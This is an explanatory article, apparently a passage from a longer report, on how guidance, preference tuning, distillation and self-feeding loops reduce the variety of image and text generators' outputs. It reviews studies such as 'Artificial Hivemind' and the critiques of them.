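| 20 | 60 | 54.7 |

The crowding reduces the exaggeration by about a tenth. In this perfectly balanced case, both peaks remain, and half the samples fall on each side at every guidance strength.

Pfrommer and colleagues then checked the predictions on two public image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX-Klein-9B, and on models they had trained on ImageNet. For each prompt, such as a red fox in a snowy forest or a ceramic teapot, they made 10,000 pictures at each guidance strength, reusing the same starting noise, and sorted them into clusters of similar pictures. As guidance rose, the clusters moved outwards along the predicted direction and showed no net movement along randomly chosen ones. The outward movement is weak evidence,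 because they had defined the predicted direction by where each cluster ended up at the highest strength. Better evidence is that the clusters leaned inwards at high strengths, as the crowding effect requires.

The most informative test used prompts whose pictures divide into two kinds, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. If the two kinds are equally likely, the simple power rule gives no reason for guidance to favour either, because squaring two equal probabilities leaves them equal. Pfrommer and colleagues predicted that guidance would favour whichever kind the zero-noise picture belonged to.

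They couldn't use a canvas of actual zeros, because it is unlike anything in the model's training data and often produces flat or striped images. Instead, they removed the broad patterns that determine the layout from the starting noise and kept the fine grain. They kept the 29 of 54 candidate prompts that produced both kinds of picture. They then made 512 pictures per prompt at each strength from 1 to 12 and had an AI model label each one by kind.

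On the prompts they charted, the share of pictures matching the near-blank start grew with guidance. The main chart shows the five prompts with the largest increases, so it illustrates the direction of the effect better than its usual size. Even at a guidance strength of 12, some pictures of the other kind remained, which also agrees with the theory. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that in their model, however strong the guidance, the pull towards the zero-noise picture never becomes narrower than one of the original peaks.

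Their model assumes that pictures made without a prompt are no more spread out than the pictures within a single peak, an assumption they call unrealistic. It also assumes that the generator has learned its training data perfectly. They add that if generators become much better at working without a prompt, guidance may no longer help and their account may no longer apply.

Guided images can be typical in some ways and exaggerated in others. Reviewing earlier work, Pfrommer and colleagues mention a 2024 proof by Chidambaram and colleagues that, for some kinds of data, stronger guidance pushes samples to the edge of what fits the prompt, away from the most common examples. Both results describe a sort of caricature. A strongly guided fox is typical in pose and setting but probably redder than most foxes in the training photographs.

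The zero-noise picture depends only on the model, the prompt and the strength of guidance. Two publishers who give the same generator the same five-word prompt will get different random noise, but guidance pulls both covers towards the same picture. Many faster generators have the same bias, because developers often train them to copy the output of a guided model. Developers also use guidance in generators that predict a picture piece by piece, but the theory above covers only diffusion.

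### Why developers accept the trade

Developers use guidance because it improves quality so much. Dieleman, who works at Google DeepMind, compares it to giving the model ten times as many weights with almost no extra resources. One example is a prompt for a stained-glass window of a panda eating bamboo, which OpenAI's GLIDE model drew both without guidance and at a guidance strength of 3. A user who asked for a panda and got coloured fragments would not be satisfied just because the fragments were varied.

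People also judge pictures one or two at a time. A developer who doubled the variety of a generator's output but made each picture slightly worse would fall in the public vote that ranks image generators, because voters could not see the added variety. Later training on people's ratings narrows the output further for the same reason.

Developers limit the strength of guidance because very strong guidance also damages the pictures. In tests by Jin and colleagues, which used only ten steps per picture, a score that imitates human judgement of quality fell from 0.89 at a strength of 3 to 0.22 at 9.

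The best guidance strength also depends on the prompt. *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (Papalampidi, Wiles and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a complicated arrangement of objects may need strong guidance, while a particular artistic look may benefit from less. Its system tries several strengths at every step and keeps the one that small scoring programs rate highest. On Imagen 3, a Google image generator, people preferred the system's pictures to the standard ones in about 54 per cent of comparisons. That narrow margin suggests the standard setting was already a decent compromise for quality, though the comparisons did not measure variety.

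Some of the trade-off between quality and variety may be avoidable. Karras and colleagues improved quality without the same loss of variety by replacing the model's no-prompt prediction with one from a smaller, less-trained copy. Methods such as the one in *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) aim to restore variety in generators that are already trained.

Dieleman defends this trade-off on the grounds that the prompt usually captures most of the variation people care about, and that anyone who wants something different can ask for it. This works well for an art director who has already decided on a view from inside the lamp room, with the glass streaming and no tower in sight. But it works less well for a client who types "a lighthouse in a storm" and leaves the viewpoint, moment and mood open, as one would with an illustrator, because guidance will tend to fill them in the same way for the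 next client who types the same prompt.

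## How training on human preferences narrows the output

Guidance acts while a program is making a picture. Before that, developers usually also train the model to produce pictures that people like. This preference tuning makes the output more attractive but reduces its variety further.

### From votes to a reward model

People look at two pictures made from the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a picture and its prompt and returns a score, and training adjusts it until the pictures people chose usually score higher. The generator then makes new pictures, the reward model scores them, and training makes the generator more likely to produce pictures like the high-scoring ones. Well-known reward models for images include PickScore, ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS). Developers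 tune language models in much the same way, using pairs of written answers.

A generator trained only to score highly would end up making one picture over and over. The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the untuned model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, derive what the ideal tuned model would do under such a penalty:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

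Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is very large, tuning changes almost nothing. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring picture survives. (A Dirac delta is a distribution with all its probability at one point.)

### How a divisive picture loses

Suppose ten judges compare two covers for the book of sea stories. All ten give the cover with the white tower 7 out of 10. Four judges give the cover with the keeper's hand against the window 10, and the other six give it 3, for an average of 5.8. In a straight vote, the tower wins 6–4.

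The reward model keeps one number per picture, so it can't record that four people loved the hand. Reward models commonly work like Elo ratings, and a 6–4 vote corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 between the two scores. If the untuned generator drew the two pictures equally often, the formula gives these shares after tuning:

| Penalty strength β | Tower | Hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
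| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

With a weak penalty, the model almost always produces the picture that a modest majority prefers. If each judge could choose their favourite of the two pictures, the average mark would be 8.2 instead of 7.

Some developers remove disagreement even earlier. According to *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), HPSv3's developers trained it only on pairs where confidence in the judges' agreement exceeded 95 per cent, which would exclude a pair that split the judges 6–4. The judges also had to agree with professional artists 80 per cent of the time, and about 89 per cent of the judges were between 18 and 40.

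HPSv3, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer, can score a picture that follows the prompt below one that doesn't. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for a badly lit, noisy picture. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to a picture that complied and 11.56 to a conventional one made without that instruction. It also gives Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical attractive AI pictures score between 10 and 15. That result is less worrying, since it concerns one painting and developers use these scores to rank generated pictures.

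Reward models also give higher scores to certain looks. *Follow-Your-Preference* finds that HPSv2 scores tend to be higher for bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colours. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) altered faces one attribute at a time to make 16,000 test pictures, and found that reward models scored attractive faces higher whatever the caption. ImageReward was less affected than the others. Its judges' instructions also put the least emphasis on personal taste, so the bias may depend partly on what developers ask judges.

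### How much variety image generators lose

Liu and colleagues tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore. They measured variety partly with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of entirely different pictures in a set. With a standard tuning method, version 1.5's average reward rose from 0.27 to 0.59, while its Vendi score fell from 79 to 37. Version 3.5 Medium's Vendi score fell from 73 to 36. Adding the penalty raised the tuned models' Vendi scores only to 44 and 39, respectively. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty acts only on pictures the model still makes, so once an unusual kind stops appearing during training, nothing pushes the model to make it again.

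They made three changes to training. They generated twice as many pictures as they needed and trained on a group of similar ones, so that a few extreme scores would not dominate. They added random noise to the prompt's embedding, mostly in the early steps that settle the layout. They also gave each picture a capped bonus for differing from the others in its group. On version 1.5, the reward rose to 0.92 and the Vendi score rose to 45, recovering only about a fifth of the lost diversity. Measured by DreamSim, about half was recovered, but the bonus directly rewarded DreamSim distance, so the Vendi score is the fairer test. The method needs more computing, and its effect on quality was mixed. Compared with other tuning methods, FID, this time measured against the untuned model's pictures, was slightly worse for version 1.5 and better for version 3.5.

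Optimizing too far for a reward also damages the pictures. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score well on LAION's aesthetic predictor, which LAION used to select its "aesthetic" set. An earlier method, SEIKO, scored 7.80 on the predictor, but its pictures scored −1.69 on ImageReward, which also depends on the prompt, and 0.24 for variety, measured with DreamSim. Kang and colleagues' method scored 7.87 on the predictor, 1.14 on ImageReward and 0.53 for variety.

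The method gives less weight to the early, noisy steps, where it is hard to tell how the picture will turn out. It uses a fast helper model to predict the finished picture, and it stores earlier pictures for reuse in training. Without the store, the aesthetic score rose to 8.06 and variety fell from 0.58 to 0.56. Weighting all steps equally also raised the aesthetic score, but variety and the match to the prompt dropped sharply. Losing a few tenths of a point seems acceptable, because the aesthetic score also rewards unnatural pictures.

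The most serious finding concerns requests for something unusual. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, wrote 3,200 prompts that each asked for a particular kind of face, art style, layout or tone. They compared FLUX.1-dev before and after tuning on HPS-v2.1, using an existing method, Flow-GRPO, and their own:

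| Measure | Untuned | Flow-GRPO | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Art styles | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Layouts | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.636 |
| Tones | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.412 |
| HPS reward | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Accuracy of objects and their attributes | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 |

The version tuned with Flow-GRPO lost three-quarters of its style score, and some tuned versions also ignored requests for black and white. Heavy tuning can therefore leave a model less able to do what users ask, which weakens Dieleman's defence of guidance, that anyone who wants something different can ask for it.

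Chen and colleagues noticed that the reward model gave high scores to glossy pictures, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered their scores. Their program learns a more general correction of this kind by adjusting the prompt's embedding, then tunes the generator on the corrected score. The tuned generator got a lower HPS reward than Flow-GRPO and was slightly less accurate than the untuned model. Chen and colleagues designed the variety test themselves, so an independent check would be useful, but the gap in styles is too wide to be explained by a flaw in the test.

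Tuning can also reduce both variety and quality. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* that one method, RAFT, cut Stable Diffusion 3's variety score from 5.08 to 1.85 and its aesthetic score from 5.53 to 4.54. Their own method weakens the penalty for diverging from the original model when a picture is good and strengthens it when a picture is poor.

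All these experiments used public models, and the researchers often optimized hard for the reward to expose the problem. Companies may stop tuning sooner, so the figures probably overstate how much preference tuning has narrowed the output of a typical commercial generator.

### Stories from language models

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of language models, publish the model at each stage of training, so the untuned model can be compared directly with its tuned versions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 16 answers from each version to every prompt. On story prompts, the untuned model's answers had a Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct items in a set, of 6.9. The two fully tuned versions each scored about 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the tuned stories more than 97 per cent of the time. One tuned version's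 stories became more alike even though their wording became much more varied, so a reader who looked only at vocabulary would have missed the change.

Developers usually train a model on example answers before preference tuning, and most of the loss happened at that earlier stage. Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss at each stage, averaged over 15 tasks. The version trained on answers from just two other models lost 62 per cent of its original variety at the example stage and 4 per cent at the preference stage. The version trained on more varied examples lost 38 and 23 per cent. Both kept little more than a third of their original variety.

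Larger models lose more variety in tuning. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time". An AI judge labelled each story's main character, location, genre and other features. Larger untuned models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models generally told less varied stories, probably because they imitate the example answers used in tuning more closely.

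Springer and colleagues then trained their own models to write a few tags, such as a topic or a place, before each passage. They tuned these models on example answers without changing how the models chose tags. On a variety scale, their largest untuned model scored 8.56, compared with 6.88 after ordinary tuning and 8.30 with their method. Accuracy on general-knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed. The tags have to be in the training data from the start, so a developer can't simply add them to a finished model. In the samples, the model with ordinary tuning wrote about a girl named Alice in a tiny moonlit cottage. The tagged model wrote a tale set in Baghdad and another about soaring crime and a decline in medicine, which were different but not obviously better stories.

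### Filters, rewritten prompts, house styles and fast versions

Developers also narrow the range by choosing what a model learns from. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audits LAION's aesthetic predictor, which gave about 1.2 billion pictures a score of at least 4.5 but only about 625,000 of them, or one in 1,900, a score of 6.5 or more. Researchers widely use the smaller set to fine-tune image generators. Lee, Millon and colleagues at Krea, a company that makes image generators, argue in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that such filters can reject a blurry picture even when the blur was deliberate. For Krea 2, they used quality scores only to discard extremely poor pictures, and they kept AI-generated images out of the main training data because even a small share skewed the output.

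Many image services also rewrite short prompts before passing them to the generator. A language model might expand "a lighthouse in a storm" into three sentences describing a white tower, black rocks and a breaking wave. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) reports that longer prompts reduce variety because they leave less unspecified, but that using several different rewrites increases it. The effect therefore depends on whether the rewriter produces substantially different rewrites each time. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) reports that when a language model coordinated the rewrites for sets of ten pictures, each set was equivalent to only 4.3 to 4.6 different pictures on three generators, including GPT Image 2. Lee and colleagues trained Krea's rewriter to encourage variation as well as quality.

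Some developers choose a house style. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes an "opinionated" model, trained to avoid the oversaturated textures common in generated pictures. In a post quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea argues that broad training suits lettering and anatomy, which have right answers, but that tuning on everyone's preferences at once harms aesthetics. A strong house style may make one company's pictures more alike but the market more varied, if companies choose different styles.

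Making image models faster can also reduce the variety of their output. In distillation, developers train a fast "student" model to do in a few steps what a slower "teacher" does in many. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) compares a 40-step teacher with a 4-step student, which often turned different starting noise into similar pictures. When the teacher handled the first step and the student the other three, most of the variety returned. Distilled models may lose variety partly because they fix the composition so early. Experiments in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) suggest that they do this in a single step, while the original models take about 30 per cent of their steps.

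Some methods lose less variety than others. *SenseFlow* (2025) reports only a mild change in variety after steering its fast model towards pictures that people prefer. The first-step problem also has a remedy that adds about 0.002 per cent more weights and leaves the student model unchanged. Krea releases both an undistilled model, which it calls "diverse, malleable", and an 8-step version for quick results.

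### When lost variety is no loss

A generator that sometimes draws a lighthouse with a melted lamp room produces more varied images than one that never does, but the extra variety is of no use to a client. Springer and colleagues likewise note that many of the varied outputs of untuned language models are poor or off topic.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, they recalculated variety using only the correct ones. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10 per cent of the loss remained, so tuning had mostly removed programs that didn't work. On mathematics problems 57 to 64 per cent remained, and on a test of following formatting instructions, 83 per cent. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variety depends on the task, since it helps in brainstorming but is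 an error when the question is the capital of France.

Illustration has no answer key, so nobody can measure exactly how much of the lost variety was mistakes and how much was good work. Some of the lost images were surely flawed, like those with melted lamp rooms. But four in ten judges liked the keeper's hand best, and a client who asks for black and white and gets colour has lost something they wanted. Chen and colleagues' tuned model scored higher than the untuned one on both variety and looks, which suggests that some of the loss under ordinary tuning was avoidable.

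## How sameness is measured, and how alike the models' own outputs are

The tuning experiments compared each model with an earlier version of itself. They show how much variety developers removed, but not whether a finished model's output is less varied than what people would have made. To find that out, researchers need a measure of how alike two works are, and human work to compare with the model's.

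### Similarity, variety and novelty

Most studies start from embeddings. Each list of numbers can be thought of as an arrow, and two works count as alike if their arrows point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Many researchers subtract this score from 1 to get a distance, so 0 means the same direction and larger distances mean the arrows are less alike.

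The variety of a whole set is then measured by its mean pairwise distance, the average distance over all the pairs in it. For ten pictures, that is an average over 45 pairs. The average falls as the pictures become more alike. The Vendi score is calculated from the same pairwise similarities.

Measuring novelty requires a second collection, usually of earlier works. A researcher can take the distance from a new work to the nearest earlier one, or the average distance to all of them. The choice of collection matters as much as the formula. *IDEAFix* (2026), which tests prompts meant to free language models from obvious ideas, compares each idea with common knowledge to measure how unusual it is. It then uses the same formula to compare the idea with all the ideas the models gave for the same prompt, which measures how alike the models are.

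Researchers can also have people rate the works instead of using embeddings. In the standard method, several trained judges score each work independently, and the researchers check that the judges broadly agree before averaging their scores. People notice things that an embedding can miss, such as a joke or an impractical idea. But judges score works one at a time, and nobody can remember 800 ideas well enough to say how alike they are as a set.

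### Eight book covers

Suppose a publisher has two older covers for sea stories, one showing a tower and one a ship, and gets three new covers from illustrators and three from an image generator. To keep the arithmetic short, each cover's embedding here has only three numbers, which measure how much of the picture is tower, ship, and glowing, dreamlike sky. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none of them labeled.

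| Cover | Embedding | Distance to nearest older cover |
|---|---|---|
| Older: tower | (5, 0, 0) | |
| Older: ship | (0, 5, 0) | |
| Illustrator: tower under a glowing sky | (4, 0, 3) | 0.2 |
| Illustrator: ship under a glowing sky | (0, 4, 3) | 0.2 |
| Illustrator: tower and ship | (4, 3, 0) | 0.2 |
| Generator: glowing sky alone | (0, 0, 5) | 1.0 |
| Generator: glowing sky, small tower | (3, 0, 4) | 0.4 |
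| Generator: glowing sky, small ship | (0, 3, 4) | 0.4 |

Every arrow has length 5, so the similarity of two covers is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by 25. For the first two illustrators' covers the sum is 4×0 + 0×4 + 3×3 = 9, which gives a similarity of 0.36 and a distance of 0.64. The other two pairs of illustrators' covers are 0.36 and 0.52 apart, so the mean distance across the three pairs is 0.51. The generator's covers are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.36 apart, with a mean of 0.25.

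Every generated cover is at least twice as novel as any of the illustrators' covers, but the generated set is half as varied as theirs. An editor comparing one cover with the back catalogue would prefer the generator for novelty, while a bookseller displaying all the new covers together would see three in a row with glowing skies.

A different embedding could change the result. For example, one that ignored skies would drop the third number, so the vectors for the illustrator's tower under a glowing sky and the generator's small tower would point in exactly the same direction.

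### Language models compared with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, found this pattern in real data. They gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven language models, each from a different developer. One test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a fork. Another gives a starting word and asks for the next word that comes to mind, then the next, for up to 20 words. The last asks for ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. They scored the originality of each respondent's answers by their distance from the prompt or from each other. They also measured how far apart different respondents' answers were.

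| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Mean pairwise distance: models | Mean pairwise distance: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chain | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models did about as well as people, slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on one. As a group, their outputs were much more alike than people's on all three. Using models from different companies added very little variety. On a longer list of objects, five models from Meta's Llama family had a mean distance of 0.441, against 0.445 for the seven unrelated models.

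Part of the gap comes from the form of the answers. Wenger and Kenett's first prompt drew longer answers from the models than people gave, so they reworded it until the lengths roughly matched, which raised the models' distance from 0.427 to 0.459. When they kept only the one-word answers, the models scored 0.708 and the people 0.850, and the gap fell from 0.28 to 0.14. About half of the original difference may therefore reflect shared phrasing, since texts that share words get similar embeddings. The remaining gap is large by the usual statistical standards.

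The prompt also matters. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be bold and novel and promised them $200 for the top score, the distance on the unusual-uses test rose to 0.576, still well below the human figure. But telling them to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the increase evidently has little to do with creativity.

The people were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid survey respondents, and some could have used a chatbot. The researchers removed 12 suspected bots and compared the rest with older data that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common. The older groups varied about as much, so the human side of the comparison looks sound. The model side is weaker because it covers only seven models, all from 2024, which is a small sample of the technology.

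### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, ran a much larger test using requests that people had typed into a chatbot. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests, picked 100, and had each of more than 70 language models answer every one 50 times. In the main results, which cover 25 models, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

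Different models' answers were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a page about wealth and self-help, though both models come from Alibaba. In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. Plotted in two dimensions, the answers formed one large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

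The main objection concerns what a score of 0.8 means. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and roughly a length, so they score far above answers to unrelated requests even if their ideas differ. Using answers shared by the original researchers, they measured the similarity of pairs that made different points, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median was between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, against 61 per cent of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. The models do repeat themselves two to three times as often as expected under this stricter comparison, but the original comparison made the effect look much bigger.

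Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each time metaphor compared time to, without using embeddings. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent used a river and 13.6 per cent a weaver. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2 per cent used a river and 3.3 per cent weaving. The description of two clusters is therefore wrong, mostly because the second one hardly exists. For a reader worried about sameness, about 90 per cent of answers using the same metaphor is more troubling than two clusters would be, and the critics say they don't dispute the concentration.

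Time was an unusually repetitive topic. Across the 12 topics the critics tried, including love, food and the internet, the most common idea accounted for about 48 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify. Time's ranking depends on the measure, though. It was the least varied topic by mean pairwise distance within each model. It was among the most varied by measures that count how many different directions the answers spread in, because the few answers that weren't about rivers differed widely from one another.

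Rewording the request changed some measures far more than others. When the prompt told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the number of embedding directions used across all the answers rose from about 44 to 120, and the most common idea's share fell to about a third. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance, and the labelling model could no longer classify about two in five answers. Embedding measures can therefore show a big gain in variety when the main change is in imagery and phrasing. The critics repeated their tests with an embedding model from Google and got much the same results.

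A last measure in the original paper takes the 50 most similar answers to a request and counts how many of the 25 models wrote them. The average was about eight, well short of the 22 or so expected if the models were indistinguishable. If every model had its own distinct style of answer, the count would be one.

Neither paper has usable human answers to compare with the models' answers. "Time is a river" goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might well use the metaphor often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and dropped them. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the one Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It presents the unrelated answers only as a guide to the scale, and describes changes to training as one part of a remedy. Wenger and Kenett still provide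 the best evidence that models are more alike than people, because they compared the two.

AI-written essays and stories are also alike by other measures. Dhingra cites work by Moon and colleagues in which each extra AI-written essay added less variety to a collection than each extra human-written one, and the difference grew as the collection did. Dhingra also cites a study in which AI stories differed in wording but reused the same plot elements.

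### Better ideas, one at a time

AI now scores very well when people rate ideas one at a time. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents with 341 from teams of people. Each agent was a copy of a language model that took part in a discussion with others. The teams had three or six members and worked on problems such as plastic waste, staff turnover and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". A language model rewrote every idea in the same plain style, at about 100 words, so that five judges could score it without knowing its source.

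The judges gave the AI ideas an average of 0.53 for novelty, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the human ideas 0.31. Usefulness was about equal, at 0.58 and 0.57. The researchers defined creativity as novelty times usefulness, which came to 0.297 for AI and 0.151 for people, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen AI idea would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 86 times in 100. Single AI agents also scored above people, at between 0.253 and 0.306, and the best teams of agents scored higher still.

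The best 5 per cent of AI ideas also scored higher for creativity than the best 5 per cent of human ideas, averaging 0.53 against 0.37. This matters for illustration because a client needs only one good idea.

Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, got a similar result with 1,212 ideas and an older model, GPT-4. In one version, one agent proposed an idea and another criticised it until it scored ten out of ten, usually after about four exchanges. Pairs of agents beat 102 human pairs on creativity and novelty in all three tasks. A single agent that answered once did no better than people on the broadest task, finding ways for society to save water. The two studies are not fully independent because they share two researchers, and neither used professional creatives. Many of the people in Hu and colleagues' experiment were students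 with 12 minutes per problem.

These results are compatible with Wenger and Kenett's because Hu and colleagues' main results score ideas one at a time, like the last column of the table of covers, and don't measure the distance between the final AI ideas. There is a hint that the AI ideas weren't near-copies. The judges scored novelty relative to the other solutions, and AI had written about 93 per cent of the pool, so many variations on one idea should have scored lower. The researchers also removed only about 20 of 4,740 generated ideas for being identical to others or irrelevant. But each task had more than 800 ideas to judge, so near-repeats hundreds of entries apart would be easy to miss.

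*IDEAFix* looked for repeated ideas. Some briefs and prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models still produced similar ideas, with a strong lean towards digital and technological solutions. Prompting can therefore move ideas further from common knowledge without making them more varied.

### What image generators fill in

Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, measured how image generators fill in details that a prompt leaves open. For 30 everyday objects, they wrote prompts without such details, such as "A table in a living room", and versions that added one detail at a time, such as metal or glass. A program that answers questions about pictures checked which details appeared. The Does-It score is high when a generator varies the details evenly if the prompt doesn't specify them, and the Can-It score is high when it produces a detail that the prompt does specify.

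When the prompt left out details, all four generators favoured the same ones. Airplanes were passenger jets, tables were wooden, and birds were perched. Most of the generators could draw a military plane, a glass table or a flying bird if the prompt asked for one, which supports Dieleman's point that a user who wants something else can request it. Asking did not always work, though, as every generator kept putting pillows on a bed that the prompt said had none.

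The largest generators were the least varied by default. FLUX.1-dev, with 12 billion parameters, had a Does-It score of 0.785, while Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 1.5 billion, had 0.815. Guidance strength mattered at least as much as the choice of generator. Teotia and colleagues measured the usual trade-off from stronger guidance on images of fridges and tables. When they raised the strength from 2 to 7.5 on Meta's own model, its Does-It score fell from 0.839 to 0.802, while its Can-It score rose from 0.261 to 0.315.

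The Does-It score is highest when every option appears equally often, so a generator that drew as many military planes as passenger jets would score higher for an unrealistic mix. Comparing the outputs with the training data is more useful. Teotia and colleagues trained a version of Meta's model on one public collection of captioned pictures and scored the collection in the same way. The correlation between the details in the training pictures and those in the generated ones was 0.85. The generator mostly reproduced the patterns in its source, so if most bowls in the training pictures are ceramic, most generated bowls will be too.

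A correlation can't show whether the generator exaggerated those habits, because it would be just as high if every imbalance had doubled. Flying birds were fairly common in the training pictures but rare in the output, which suggests that something beyond copying is happening. The study left out people, and its generators are now at least two years old, so the scores show a general tendency rather than how current products perform.

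### A game of telephone between two programs

In a paper published in the journal *Patterns* in December 2025, Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau studied what happens when programs work from each other's output with no person involved. They gave a prompt to the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, had LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, caption the result, and used that caption as the next prompt. They repeated this for 100 rounds. Milton reports in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* that the researchers started from 100 prompts, which a search program had chosen to be as different as possible. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) puts the total at roughly 1,000 runs.

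In one run, the prompt described a prime minister poring over documents and trying to sell a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed a man in a suit against newsprint. By the 34th, the scene was a classical library, and by the 100th it was a luxurious sitting room with red sofas and no people. Most runs ended in one of 12 kinds of picture, including Gothic cathedrals, pastoral landscapes, rainy European streets, sports scenes and stormy lighthouses. The researchers called the results "visual elevator music".

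The same thing happened with longer prompts, with more randomness, and with four other image generators and four other captioning models. Some runs lasted up to 1,000 rounds. Most had settled by about the hundredth, though a few jumped to a different motif several hundred rounds later. Hintze doesn't know why, or whether some motifs are more stable than others. Headlines gave too much weight to the number 12, because the number of groups depends on how researchers draw the boundaries. Schaeffer and colleagues got anywhere from 4 to 52 clusters of metaphors, depending on the method and the topic.

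Hintze blames the training pictures, which have in common the things people like to photograph. That is probably part of the answer, but the loop also compounds small losses. If each round kept 95 per cent of what was specific to the prompt, about 0.6 per cent would remain after 100 rounds. So a slight pull towards the familiar, hardly visible in one picture, would be enough to produce the sitting room. Elgammal (2026), who directs the Art & AI Lab at Rutgers University, adds in *‘Visual elevator music’* that any caption loses detail, whether a person or a machine writes it. A chain of human painters and caption-writers would drift too, and without such a chain for comparison, nobody can say how much of the drift is due to AI.

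Two further objections limit how far the loop's results apply to illustration. Stable Diffusion XL and LLaVA both date from 2023, and a current captioning model would include far more of the prime minister's troubles in its captions. More importantly, no person made any choices in the loop. An illustrator who used a generator this way would reject the empty library at round 34, and possibly the newsprint at round 1.

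Elgammal replies that the loop is a diagnostic test, showing what the systems keep when no one steps in, and that much online content already passes from pictures to text and back. He concludes that cultural stagnation is "already happening". The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it didn't measure culture. It does show that repeated use can narrow a generator's output without retraining.

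### When models train on model output

Retraining could narrow the output further. People post generated pictures online and developers collect training pictures from the web, so new generators are trained partly on the output of earlier ones. Several papers warned about this in 2024. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that models trained on their own output progressively lose quality or variety unless each generation gets enough fresh real data.

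Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied within the year with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They found that collapse follows when each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but the damage stays limited if developers keep the original data and add the new output to it. Schaeffer later led the critique of the hivemind study.

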